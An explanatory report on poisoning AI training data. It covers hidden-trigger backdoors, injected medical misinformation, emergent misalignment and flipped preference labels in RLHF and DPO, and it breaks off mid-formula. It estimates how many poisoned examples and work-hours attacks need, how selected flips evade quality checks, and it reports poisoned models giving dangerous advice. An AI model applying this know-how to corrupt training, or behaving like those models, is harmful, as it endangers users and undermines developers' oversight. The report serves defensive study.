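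The motives in the known cases vary. The spammers who targeted Gmail stood to make money from a weaker filter. Anonymous wanted to win a poll and thought obscene words in digitised books would be funny. The people who stole Mercor's data could profit by selling it unaltered, at an alleged asking price of $1 million. A rival company or a government might have reasons to corrupt a particular model, but the reports contain no accusation that one has done so.

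Workers may also have grievances. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor's contracts often end without warning, and that contractors accused it of dismissing them, then offering them another project at much lower pay. The article describes lawsuits and complaints but no sabotage. Mercor also keeps contractors from knowing whose model they are training, which would make it harder for someone with a grudge against one developer to tell whether they were harming it.

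Some people openly want to damage AI models in general. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign, launched in January 2026, that asks website owners to hide links in their pages to computer code containing errors, so that programs collecting training text will find it. The organisers say on the campaign's website that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species and that they want to damage it. An anonymous member told *The Register* that the people behind the campaign work for major US AI companies.

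Poison Fountain targets web data collected for pretraining and does not involve labels. Landymore says it is unclear how many websites will take part or whether developers will filter the material out.

Its supporters argue that regulation can't stop a technology that is already available worldwide, so sabotage is the only option left. Others who favour poisoning object more narrowly that developers took people's work without permission. Artists, for example, can use software that subtly alters their images so that models trained on them learn badly. The case for protest is stronger here, because the artist is defending their own work and a developer can avoid the harm by not training on it.

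Critics worry that poisoning would harm bystanders. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, calls poisoning a form of protest and a real security concern, and warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. If Poison Fountain worked, a model might write faulty code for a hospital or a small business that had no say in how the developer gathered its data. Supporters could reply that less reliable models would discourage people from depending on them, but this requires users to notice the errors before they rely on them. Much of the danger of poisoned data is that they may not.

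The argument about consent is also harder to apply to labellers, who accepted payment to give honest judgements, than to website owners, who never agreed to supply training data. Labellers who object to the work or the pay can refuse tasks, organise or go to court, as some of Mercor's contractors have done, without putting the model's users at risk.

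## Hidden triggers and general behaviour need different amounts

The number of examples a saboteur would have to corrupt depends on what they want to change. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents regardless of the training set's size, while Kearns and Li proved that lowering a model's general accuracy requires corrupting a share of the data. The two results are compatible if a poisoned example competes mainly with clean examples about the same inputs, because no clean examples contain the secret trigger but all of them affect general behaviour.

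Suppose a developer has a million clean examples, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, concern one medicine, and an attacker adds 500 poisoned examples.

| Target of the poison | Clean examples on the same inputs | Poisoned share of those inputs | Poison needed to equal the clean examples | The same with ten times the clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret trigger | 0 | 100% | None to equal | None to equal |
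| The medicine | 1,000 | 33% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| All inputs | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

For the trigger, the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the behaviour. For the medicine, they need a certain share, but only of the 1,000 examples about it. The last column assumes the medicine still accounts for 0.1% of the larger set. If the developer's next nine million examples never mentioned the medicine, the 500 poisoned ones would still make up a third of the material on it.

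If the attacker flipped existing labels on the medicine instead of adding examples, 500 would be enough to equal the correct ones.

Competition of this kind is an explanation of the published results, but it has not been proven. It also doesn't specify which inputs count as the same. Models generalise, so a false statement about one medicine may affect answers about others, and correct statements about other medicines may counteract the false one.

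### Triggers that ordinary users also type

If the explanation is right, a trigger that often appears in clean data should work less well than one that never does. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) collected some evidence on this while comparing how easily 22 language models could be poisoned. They corrupted preference comparisons and trained the models on them with direct preference optimisation. In one attack, they added a trigger to the prompts in 3% of the comparisons and rewrote the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They measured success by how much more often a model's answers mentioned the subject than those of a model trained on clean data.

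The Tesla experiments used eight triggers on two of the models, always at 3%. The word "please" raised mentions of Tesla by 6.7 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 3.4 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. A phrase about saving energy, unrelated to the conversation, raised them by 93.6 and 99.5 points. Competition from other training examples would explain the difference, since many prompts contain "please" and their preferred answers do not mention Tesla.

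However, Fu and colleagues did not report this as a test of competition, and some triggers don't fit the pattern. The common word "think" raised mentions by 57 points in one model and 88 in the other. The question "What do you think?" raised them by only 5.6 points in Llama-3-8B but by 64.8 in Qwen-1.5-14B, although the clean data was the same. Across the 22 models, the average rise over the four subjects with that question ranged from 0.7 to 82 points.

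Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate between 0.01% and 5% and fitted a formula to the results. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B it is

ln f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate. The formula gives 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but their formula doesn't support this at the low end. At a rate of 0.01%, it raises the frequency by about a seventieth of its already tiny starting value. The formula is only approximate in any case, since the version for Trump in the same model predicts that 189% of answers would mention him at a rate of 3%.

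In another of their experiments, a model applied a planted behaviour to inputs that neither the clean nor the poisoned examples covered. They put the current year in every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 in the clean examples and 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B then scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts with a clean year and 27 on prompts with a poisoned one. It scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, but stayed at 63 for 2020 and 2021. The model had apparently learned to be less helpful in later years, and no clean example contradicted that rule.

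### False statements about medicine

False claims about a well-documented topic compete with much more existing text. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University replaced parts of The Pile, a public text collection, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents.

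Alber and colleagues then lowered the amount of misinformation, looking for a harmless level. At the lowest level, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with falsehoods about vaccines. According to a passage Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles, which a language model wrote for five dollars, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the harmful content came in response to adversarial prompts, so the increase may differ in everyday use.

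The attack was larger relative to its topic than the 0.001% figure suggests. If the 60 topics had equal shares of the 4.5%, each would account for 0.075% of the documents, and the poison would be about 1.3% of the material on its topic. This estimate is rough because it compares tokens with documents, and because vaccines may be a larger topic than most. Correct material would still outnumber the falsehoods by about 75 to one, so if the two compete, one would expect a modest effect.

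Other results from the study are harder to explain this way. TechSpot says the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the misinformation did not cover. It also reports that at the lowest level of poisoning, over 7% of answers contained incorrect information, but it gives no figure for a clean model, so it is unclear how many of those errors came from the poison.

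Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the attacker needs a constant share of the training data. If only the number of articles mattered, 2,000 would still be enough. Because the attacker's articles compete with correct material on vaccines, the larger figure is more likely, provided that the bigger training set also contains about 20 times as much of that material. The difference would hardly affect the attacker's budget, but it could affect their chances of getting the articles into the training data.

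### How general quality declines

Halder and colleagues studied the case with the most competition, a model's general ability to predict text. They pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text and added poisoned conversations in which a trigger led to gibberish or French. They used higher poisoning rates than most backdoor studies, because they wanted to measure damage on ordinary text without the trigger. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one of the same design on the same amount of text, and compared the two models' perplexity. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

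Δ = (poisoned perplexity / clean perplexity) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If the clean model's perplexity is 20 and the poisoned model's is 21, Δ is 0.05, or 5%. The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by removing most of the poison. The table shows this for an invented case in which a 10% poisoning rate raises perplexity by 20%.

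| Exponent a | Increase with 10% poison | Increase with 1% poison | Reduction in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.2% | 100 times |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 20% | 6.3% | 3.2 times |

Removing 90% of the poisoned data eliminates nearly all the damage if a is 2, but leaves almost a third of it if a is 0.5.

Standard theory predicts an exponent of 2. Take a model with a single parameter w, and let the loss be w²/2 on clean examples and (w − 1)²/2 on poisoned ones. Clean data alone would put w at 0. With a share ε of poison, training minimises

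(1 − ε) × w²/2 + ε × (w − 1)²/2

which is lowest at w = ε. The parameter has moved in proportion to the poison, but the loss on clean examples has risen only to ε²/2. With 10% poison the increase is 0.005, and with 1% it is 0.00005. A smooth curve is almost flat at its lowest point, so a small move away from it costs very little. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters if the loss is smooth enough and curves upwards in every direction from the clean optimum.

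Yet the exponents they fitted to their language models were fractional and changed with model size and over the course of training. A smooth loss cannot produce a fractional exponent under these conditions, so they propose that the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples contain much of what there is to learn.

To see how this could happen, imagine a training method that limits the influence of any one example to a cap τ. A higher cap lets the model learn more from rare clean examples, so the error from ignoring them shrinks as τ^(−β). It also gives each poisoned example more influence, so the error from poison grows as ε × τ^γ. The numbers β and γ describe how quickly each error changes. The two errors are equal when τ = ε^(−1/(β + γ)), and at that point both are proportional to ε^(β/(β + γ)). Since the damage grows with the square of the error, the exponent is

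a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β and γ are equal, a is 1. If β is 1 and γ is 3, a is 0.5. As the tail gets lighter, β grows and a returns towards 2.

Language-model training has no explicit cap of this kind, but Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping after a limited time has a similar effect, because the parameters have not yet settled in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In their account, a larger model's exponent should lie between 1 and 2 near the end of training, while a smaller model's can fall below 1. They present this as a hypothesis and call for more experiments at very low poisoning rates.

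They also solved a simplified model exactly, and the solution closely resembles the competition described above. In this model, each example gives information about one feature. When clean data is scarce, each feature has only a few clean examples and a single poisoned one can overwhelm them, so the damage depends on how many features the poison reaches. When clean data is plentiful, every feature has many clean examples to dilute the poison. For one moderately heavy tail, the exponent is 0.5 when clean data is scarce and 1 when it is plentiful. With the heaviest tails, scarce clean data gives the higher exponent.

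A power law in the poisoning rate supports the view that an attacker must poison a certain share of the data, at least when the aim is to raise perplexity. If C and a stayed the same, raising perplexity by 5% would take ten times as many poisoned examples in a training set ten times as large. But C and a both change during training, so the number needed may not grow exactly in proportion.

### When wrong answers on one subject change the whole model

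Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers about one subject can affect its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code and did not warn the user about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI measured how much incorrect data it takes to make a model misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each time and varied the share that were wrong. With subtly incorrect health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples (1,500) were wrong. With insecure code, 75% caused only mild misalignment. The researchers caution that these figures are not a lower bound, since other studies had poisoned models with much smaller shares.

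They also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were wrong, although they still found no misaligned answers in their tests. They suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones most likely to give them. These characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the effect spreads beyond the subject of the training data.

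Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o with 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. They varied the share of correct answers from 10% to 90% and used both obvious and subtle errors. Performance and behaviour recovered reliably once at least half the answers were correct. In finance, health and law, misalignment was noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong. Mixing correct and incorrect code did not affect misalignment.

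Their paper's results section calls the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant, but the abstract says that this much dramatically degrades performance on the subject. Their figure for 100% correct data comes from GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the wrong answers from that of fine-tuning itself.

It is unclear why OpenAI found misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, while Ouyang, T and Jin needed more than 75%. Both teams used the same model and the same number of examples, but wrote different wrong answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that reported rates of misalignment depend on the dataset, the model and the training setup, so neither 25% nor 75% is a general threshold. Two models with the same rate of misalignment may also misbehave in entirely different ways.

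The thresholds also depend on the test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they told it to format its answers as Python code, which made the prompts resemble the bad training examples, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate on these prompts was still 22.3%, and even with 5% they produced some misaligned answers.

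This fits the competition explanation well. The ordinary questions resembled the helpful conversations, so even a small share of those conversations kept the answers normal. The mixture had no examples of good behaviour when writing code. OpenAI's researchers mixed insecure code with secure code, which competes with it directly, so their 75% figure isn't comparable with this result.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar result with recipes. Every fish recipe in the training data contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. For a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned. The bad behaviour had spread from recipes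 to other conversations about the sea, so poisoned examples can affect a much broader range of inputs than their own topic.

For some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further, which competition does not explain. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models on each of three mixtures, and the difference was too large to be chance.

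### Backdoors made only from wrong labels

Most of the backdoors described so far require an attacker to write or edit training examples as well as label them. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed that an attacker can plant one in an image classifier by flipping the labels on a fraction of the training images, without changing any of the images.

A later paper on detecting such attacks, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), explains how this is possible. The attackers first train classifiers on a copy of the data that contains the trigger and record how the parameters change. They then flip labels on the clean images, choosing flips that push a new classifier through similar changes. The new classifier ends up with the backdoor even though none of its training images contained the trigger.

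The flipped labels compete with correct labels on similar images, so Jha, Hayase and Oh describe a trade-off between accuracy on clean images and success with the trigger, and judge attacks by how well they balance the two. Their method worked on three collections of small images and four network designs, including when the attacker had limited knowledge of the design, the training settings or the data.

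An ordinary worker could not easily carry out this attack, because the attacker must choose which labels to flip from across the whole dataset. A platform operator could, and so could someone who controlled the only labelling model. The attack was stronger still when the labels were probabilities instead of single categories, and labelling models can supply such labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* also points out that the flips need not fall in one category, so a defence that looks for a single suspicious category can miss them. These experiments all used images, and do not show that flipping labels alone could plant a secret trigger in a chatbot.

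### Do complex behaviours need more examples?

Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-stealing backdoor needed far more poisoned examples than Souly and colleagues' harmful-answer backdoor. This may be because a more complex behaviour gives a model more to learn, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to tell.

*PoisonBench* allows a closer comparison because it tested different behaviours on the same models at the same poisoning rate. In a second attack, Fu and colleagues added a trigger to 5% of the comparisons in another dataset and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They targeted one quality at a time and scored the results with an automated grader. When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty never fell by more than 12 points. This shows that some behaviours are harder to change than others, but not that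 complexity is the reason. Honesty is not obviously more complex than helpfulness, and the swapped answers may have differed less in honesty.

A behaviour may also be hard to plant because training on clean data counteracts it. Later safety training gives a model many examples of how to respond to harmful requests and none of how to respond to a trigger for gibberish. This difference, rather than complexity, may be why Zhang and colleagues could plant gibberish but not compliance with harmful requests. None of these experiments varied only the complexity of a behaviour, so the question remains open.

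A model can also learn a poisoned preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which 10% of the preference comparisons rewarded negative remarks about AI whenever the subject came up. The attack led the models to make such remarks more often when answering new prompts, but less often than expected given how well they had learned the preference.

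The table below starts with triggers and ends with general quality. A dash means the researchers set a rate instead of a count. The studies measured success in different ways, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Study | Aim | Stage | Model | Count | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Worked at every size |
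| Souly and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | About 30 to 34 | 3% to 0.03% | About 80% success, by a fitted formula |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Uploading credentials after a set date | Fine-tuning | 4 billion parameters | 750 or more | Varied | Common only from about 1,000 examples |
| Rando and Tramèr | Backdoor in the reward model | Reward modelling | Reward model | 212 | 0.5% | Corrupted the reward model |
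| Rando and Tramèr | Backdoor in the final model | RLHF | Language model | About 2,100 | About 5% | Reached the final model |
| Fu and colleagues | Mentioning Tesla after a trigger | Preference training | Llama-3-8B | — | 3% | Mentions rose by 5 to 97 points, depending on the trigger |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Negative remarks when AI comes up | Preference training | Two language models | — | 10% | Models learned the preference but only partly acted on it |
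| Alber and colleagues | False claims about vaccines | Pretraining | Model trained on 100 billion tokens | 2,000 articles | 0.001% of tokens | Harmful content rose by 4.8% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Misalignment on code-like prompts | Fine-tuning | GPT-4o | — | 20% | 22.3% of answers misaligned |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Broad misalignment from wrong health advice | Fine-tuning | GPT-4o | 1,500 | 25% | Misalignment appeared |
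| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Broad misalignment from insecure code | Fine-tuning | GPT-4o | 4,500 | 75% | Mild misalignment |
| Halder and colleagues | Lower general quality | Pretraining | 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters | — | Varied | Perplexity rose as a power of the rate |

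## How corrupted preference labels reach the trained model

In RLHF, a flipped comparison reaches the language model only through the reward model's scores. Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as many flipped comparisons to change the finished language model as to change the reward model.

### Poisoning the reward model

The researchers used the 42,537 comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset in which workers had judged which of two answers was less harmful. To simulate a labeller who could both write prompts and judge answers, they picked comparisons at random, added a trigger word to the end of each selected prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They wanted a model that behaved safely on ordinary prompts but complied with any harmful request that contained the trigger.

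They fine-tuned two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, turned them into reward models and tested these on about 2,200 other comparisons. The table gives the share of test comparisons in which the safer answer got the higher score.

| Poisoning rate | Poison count | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
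| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 212 poisoned comparisons, the smaller model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts held. (One passage in the paper gives this rate as 0.05%, which is a misprint.)

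The reversal was still partial at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, where the smaller model preferred the harmful answer in only 57.5% of comparisons. The unpoisoned model preferred it in about 27%, so a model with exactly reversed preferences would prefer it in about 73%. The smaller model came close to that at a rate of 5%, which explains why more poison added little. Rando and Tramèr also found that the poisoned models became more confident in their wrong preferences as the rate rose. Six other triggers, one of them a single character, worked about as well as the first.

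### Why the second stage resists

Rando and Tramèr then used the 7-billion-parameter reward models to train language models of both sizes. They had an unpoisoned reward model score the answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. In both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. One test prompt asked whether to run over a person who was blocking the user's car and wouldn't move. With the trigger added, the larger model gave an evasive answer at a poisoning rate of 4% and answered yes at 5%.

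In reward modelling, the harmful answer already exists and the attacker only has to mark it as the better one. The attacker can't label the answers the language model writes during reinforcement learning, and the reward model's preference for harmful answers has no effect there until the language model happens to write one.

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to one in 50 prompts that contain the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it would write about four such answers among more than 42,000 in a single pass through the data. At 5% it would write about 43, and the reward model would also reward them more consistently. Rando and Tramèr expect more poison to help the attacker in both ways. They also suggest that RLHF may resist poisoning because it already has to work with labels from people who often disagree.

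The attack depends on the developer reusing the labellers' prompts in the second stage. Rando and Tramèr assumed this because Anthropic's account of its own training suggests it. If the developer used new prompts instead, the trigger would never appear in reinforcement learning, and the backdoor would have to work without that training. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels, so a real attacker might have to corrupt more than 5% of them. But they had to use answers that Anthropic's models had written years earlier, and an attacker who could tailor prompts to the target model might need less.

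When a backdoor reached the trained model, reinforcement learning made it more general. Rando and Tramèr found that the trigger worked on unfamiliar prompts and subjects after RLHF, but not when they only fine-tuned models on the poisoned data, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

An attack limited to prompts about murder succeeded with 3% of the data poisoned, though it had limited success on other harmful subjects. Because all of the poisoned examples were about murder, they must have made up well over 3% of the murder prompts.

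### Share, count and hours of work

Rando and Tramèr used the same 42,537 comparisons in every run, so the number of poisoned comparisons always rose with the poisoning rate. Their only evidence on which of the two matters comes from a run with a second pass of reinforcement learning. At a rate of 3%, two passes planted the backdoor but one did not. The backdoor was weaker than after a single pass at 5%, although the model was trained on more prompts with the trigger (about 2,550, compared with 2,130). They concluded that the rate is probably more important than the number of poisoned prompts used in training.

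This is weak evidence. They repeated only the reinforcement learning, so the model trained for two passes still took its scores from a reward model poisoned at 3%. That reward model scored the harmful answer higher in about 62% of the test comparisons with the trigger, compared with 72% for the one poisoned at 5%, and this difference alone could explain the weaker backdoor. The second pass also reused the same prompts instead of adding new ones. The poisoning rate was 3% both when the attack failed and when it succeeded, so it cannot be the only factor.

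A better experiment would keep the 2,127 poisoned comparisons and add clean ones of the same kind, training a new reward model and a new language model for each dataset size. If the backdoor stayed equally strong as the dataset grew fourfold, that would show that its strength depends on the number of poisoned comparisons. If it disappeared and came back only when the researchers raised the poison to 5% again, that would show that it depends on the poisoned share of the dataset. They would need several runs at each size, because reinforcement learning is unstable, and a check that longer training didn't cause any difference.

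The answer greatly affects how much work an attack takes. The table assumes a worker spends three minutes on each comparison.

| Comparisons in the dataset | Share taken by 2,127 flips | Hours for 2,127 flips | Flips needed for a 5% share | Hours for a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,537 | 5% | 106 | 2,127 | 106 |
| 170,148 | 1.25% | 106 | 8,507 | 425 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.21% | 106 | 50,000 | 2,500 |

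Working full time, one person would need under three weeks to do 106 hours of work and more than a year to do 2,500. These are minimums, because an attacker who flips only some of the comparisons they handle would need longer.

Rando and Tramèr call a poisoning rate of 5% likely impractical, but they may be underestimating the risk for a dataset of this size. Anthropic's most prolific workers each supplied about 4% of its data. If the harmlessness work was divided in the same way, one of them labelled about 1,700 of these comparisons, not far short of the 2,127 that the attack needed. Their judgement is more convincing for a dataset of a million comparisons, provided that the attack requires a fixed percentage of the data rather than a fixed number of labels.

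### Training directly on the comparisons

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The developer trains the language model with this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ ln( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − ln( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model currently gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a setting the developer chooses. Suppose training has made answer A ten times as probable as it was before and answer B a tenth as probable. The expression in square brackets is then 4.6. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.49 if the labeller recorded A as better and 0.95 if they recorded B as better. Training on a record that marks B as better would make B more probable and A less probable.

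If B is a harmful answer, a flipped label therefore teaches the model to write it without the model having to come up with it first, so one would expect DPO to be much easier to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, using the same 42,537 comparisons and the same kind of trigger. They used three models with about 7 billion parameters and tried both random flips and flips selected for their expected effect. GPT-4 rated the answers to 200 test prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows its average ratings for Llama 2 7B, with the trigger present, after five passes through the data.

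| Poisoning rate | Poison count | Random flips | Selected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,127 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

With DPO, random flips still had to make up 4% to 5% of the data, about the same as in RLHF. This counts against the idea that the second stage of RLHF protects the model, because DPO has no such stage and random flips were no more effective. However, the comparison is imperfect because Pathmanathan and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters, trained for more passes and measured success differently. Their figures are also rough. GPT-4 rated the model with 5% random flips as less harmful than the one with 4%, while an unpoisoned reward model ranked them the other way round.

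Choosing which labels to flip, instead of flipping them at random, lowered the share needed to about 0.5%. At that level the average rating was 3.42, almost as high as with 4% random flips. The effect was slightly weaker when measured by the reward model's scores, at 2.46 compared with 3.02. After two passes, the rating at 0.5% was only 2.09 for selected flips and 1.99 for random ones, so a developer who stopped training there would have avoided most of the harm. A lower β also made the model more vulnerable, because it lets training move the model further from its starting point.

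Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable than RLHF to deliberately selected label flips. Rando and Tramèr had flipped the comparisons with the largest difference in harmfulness, and this worked about as well on the reward model as random flips did. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages of learning protect it against selected flips, even though they give no extra protection against random ones.

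Pathmanathan and colleagues chose which comparisons to poison by first training a clean model on the whole dataset, which an ordinary labeller could not have done. The choice also depended on the model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% of their top 0.5% of comparisons in common, but Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. Someone who held the finished dataset, such as a platform operator, could make the selection, but would still need a model similar to the developer's. The 0.5% figure therefore applies to a much better-informed attacker than the 5% figure.

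### Flips without a trigger

Pathmanathan and colleagues also simulated labellers who can flip labels but can't add a trigger to the prompt. These attacks were far less effective. Flipping a selected 25% of the comparisons in Mistral 7B's training data did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random.

Random flips of 50% are the point at which the labels contain no information. If a share p of the labels is right and someone flips a share f at random, the share that is still right is

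p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × f

Flipping a random 50% of the labels leaves half of them right, however many were right to begin with. If 84% were right to begin with, flipping a random 5% leaves 80.6% right. This may explain why a model can absorb a few per cent of random flips, which only slightly weaken a signal that was already noisy. The selected flips, with 10,600 wrong labels, therefore did about as much harm as replacing every label with a coin toss. Producing those wrong labels at three minutes each would take about 530 hours.

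An attacker needs much less mislabelled data to change something other than the model's safety. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a model write longer answers, which would cost more because AI companies commonly charge by the token. They used a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and flipped 5% of the labels for harmlessness. In one version, they picked the flips at random from comparisons in which the labeller had preferred the shorter answer. In the other, which they call RankPoison, they chose flips that would lengthen the answers while affecting safety as little as possible. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with RLHF.

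The clean model's answers averaged 63 tokens. Random flips raised this to 74 and selected flips to 86. On the same prompts, the model with selected flips wrote a longer answer than the clean model 73% of the time, compared with 57% for random flips. The attack could also target prompts that shared an ordinary feature. When Wang and colleagues selected flips only from questions that began with "How", the model wrote longer answers than the clean model to 70% of such questions and 54% of the others.

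Corrupted labels can affect the trained model through both stages of RLHF without a secret word in the prompt. The preference for longer answers probably reached the trained model more easily than the preference for harmful ones because every model already writes some answers that are longer than others, so the reward model can reward length from the start. A model that nearly always refuses harmful requests produces far fewer harmful answers to reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of flipped labels mattered, because Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of flips only at 5%. If they used the whole dataset, that was about 16,500 flips, or 825 hours of work.

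The results also cast doubt on the reward model's accuracy as a warning sign. With random flips, its accuracy at recognising the safer answer barely changed, remaining at 69.9% after rounding, yet the share of harmful answers from the finished model rose from 7.4% to 13.7%. With selected flips, the share was 9.9%. Some of this may be chance, since reinforcement learning results can vary between runs. But the results suggest that a small change in a reward model can have a larger effect on the model it trains.

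In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a sharper difference between flipping labels at random and flipping selected ones. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, then scored them on standard tests of safety and general chat. They selected which labels to flip using features inside a clean reward model that responded differently to safe and unsafe answers.

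| Reward model and test | No flips | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 5% random | 5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, safety | 92.3 | 93.2 | 83.1 | 92.8 | 71.8 |
| 1 billion, chat | 89.4 | 91.9 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 3 billion, safety | 94.9 | 94.7 | 86.9 | 93.9 | 75.1 |
| 3 billion, chat | 89.1 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 90.5 |

Even at 5%, random flips hardly affected the safety score, though they lowered the chat score by about 5 points. Selected flips cut the safety score by about 20 points and left the chat score intact, so a developer who looked only at general quality would have been more worried by the random flips. Flipping just a selected 0.5%, or about 510 comparisons, lowered the safety score by 8 to 9 points.

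Shi and colleagues did not use these reward models to train a language model. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the reward model was easier to corrupt than the language model trained with it, so 510 flips could lower the safety score without making a chatbot unsafe. Like RankPoison, the attack requires access to the whole dataset and a clean reward model.

The language models in all these experiments date from 2023 or 2024, and their rewards came only from comparisons. A developer can instead score a model by running its code against tests or by having another model grade its answers against a written rubric. Flipped comparisons do not directly affect these scores, so the poisoning rates above do not apply to them. An attacker would have to corrupt the tests, the rubric or the grading model, and one false line in a rubric could affect every answer graded with it.

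### What the theory can prove

Two mathematical analyses examine how the number of corrupted comparisons depends on the size of the dataset. The first, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), covers an attacker who adds new comparisons to an existing set. It cites Baumgärtner and colleagues' *Best-of-Venom* (2024) as an earlier experiment with this kind of attack. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows everything about the training and can find a pair of answers that differ in any way the attacker chooses. It also replaces the neural network with a much simpler model, which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features.

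For RLHF with single answers, they prove that the number of added comparisons needed is at most about

( λw² + 2nw ) / 0.2785

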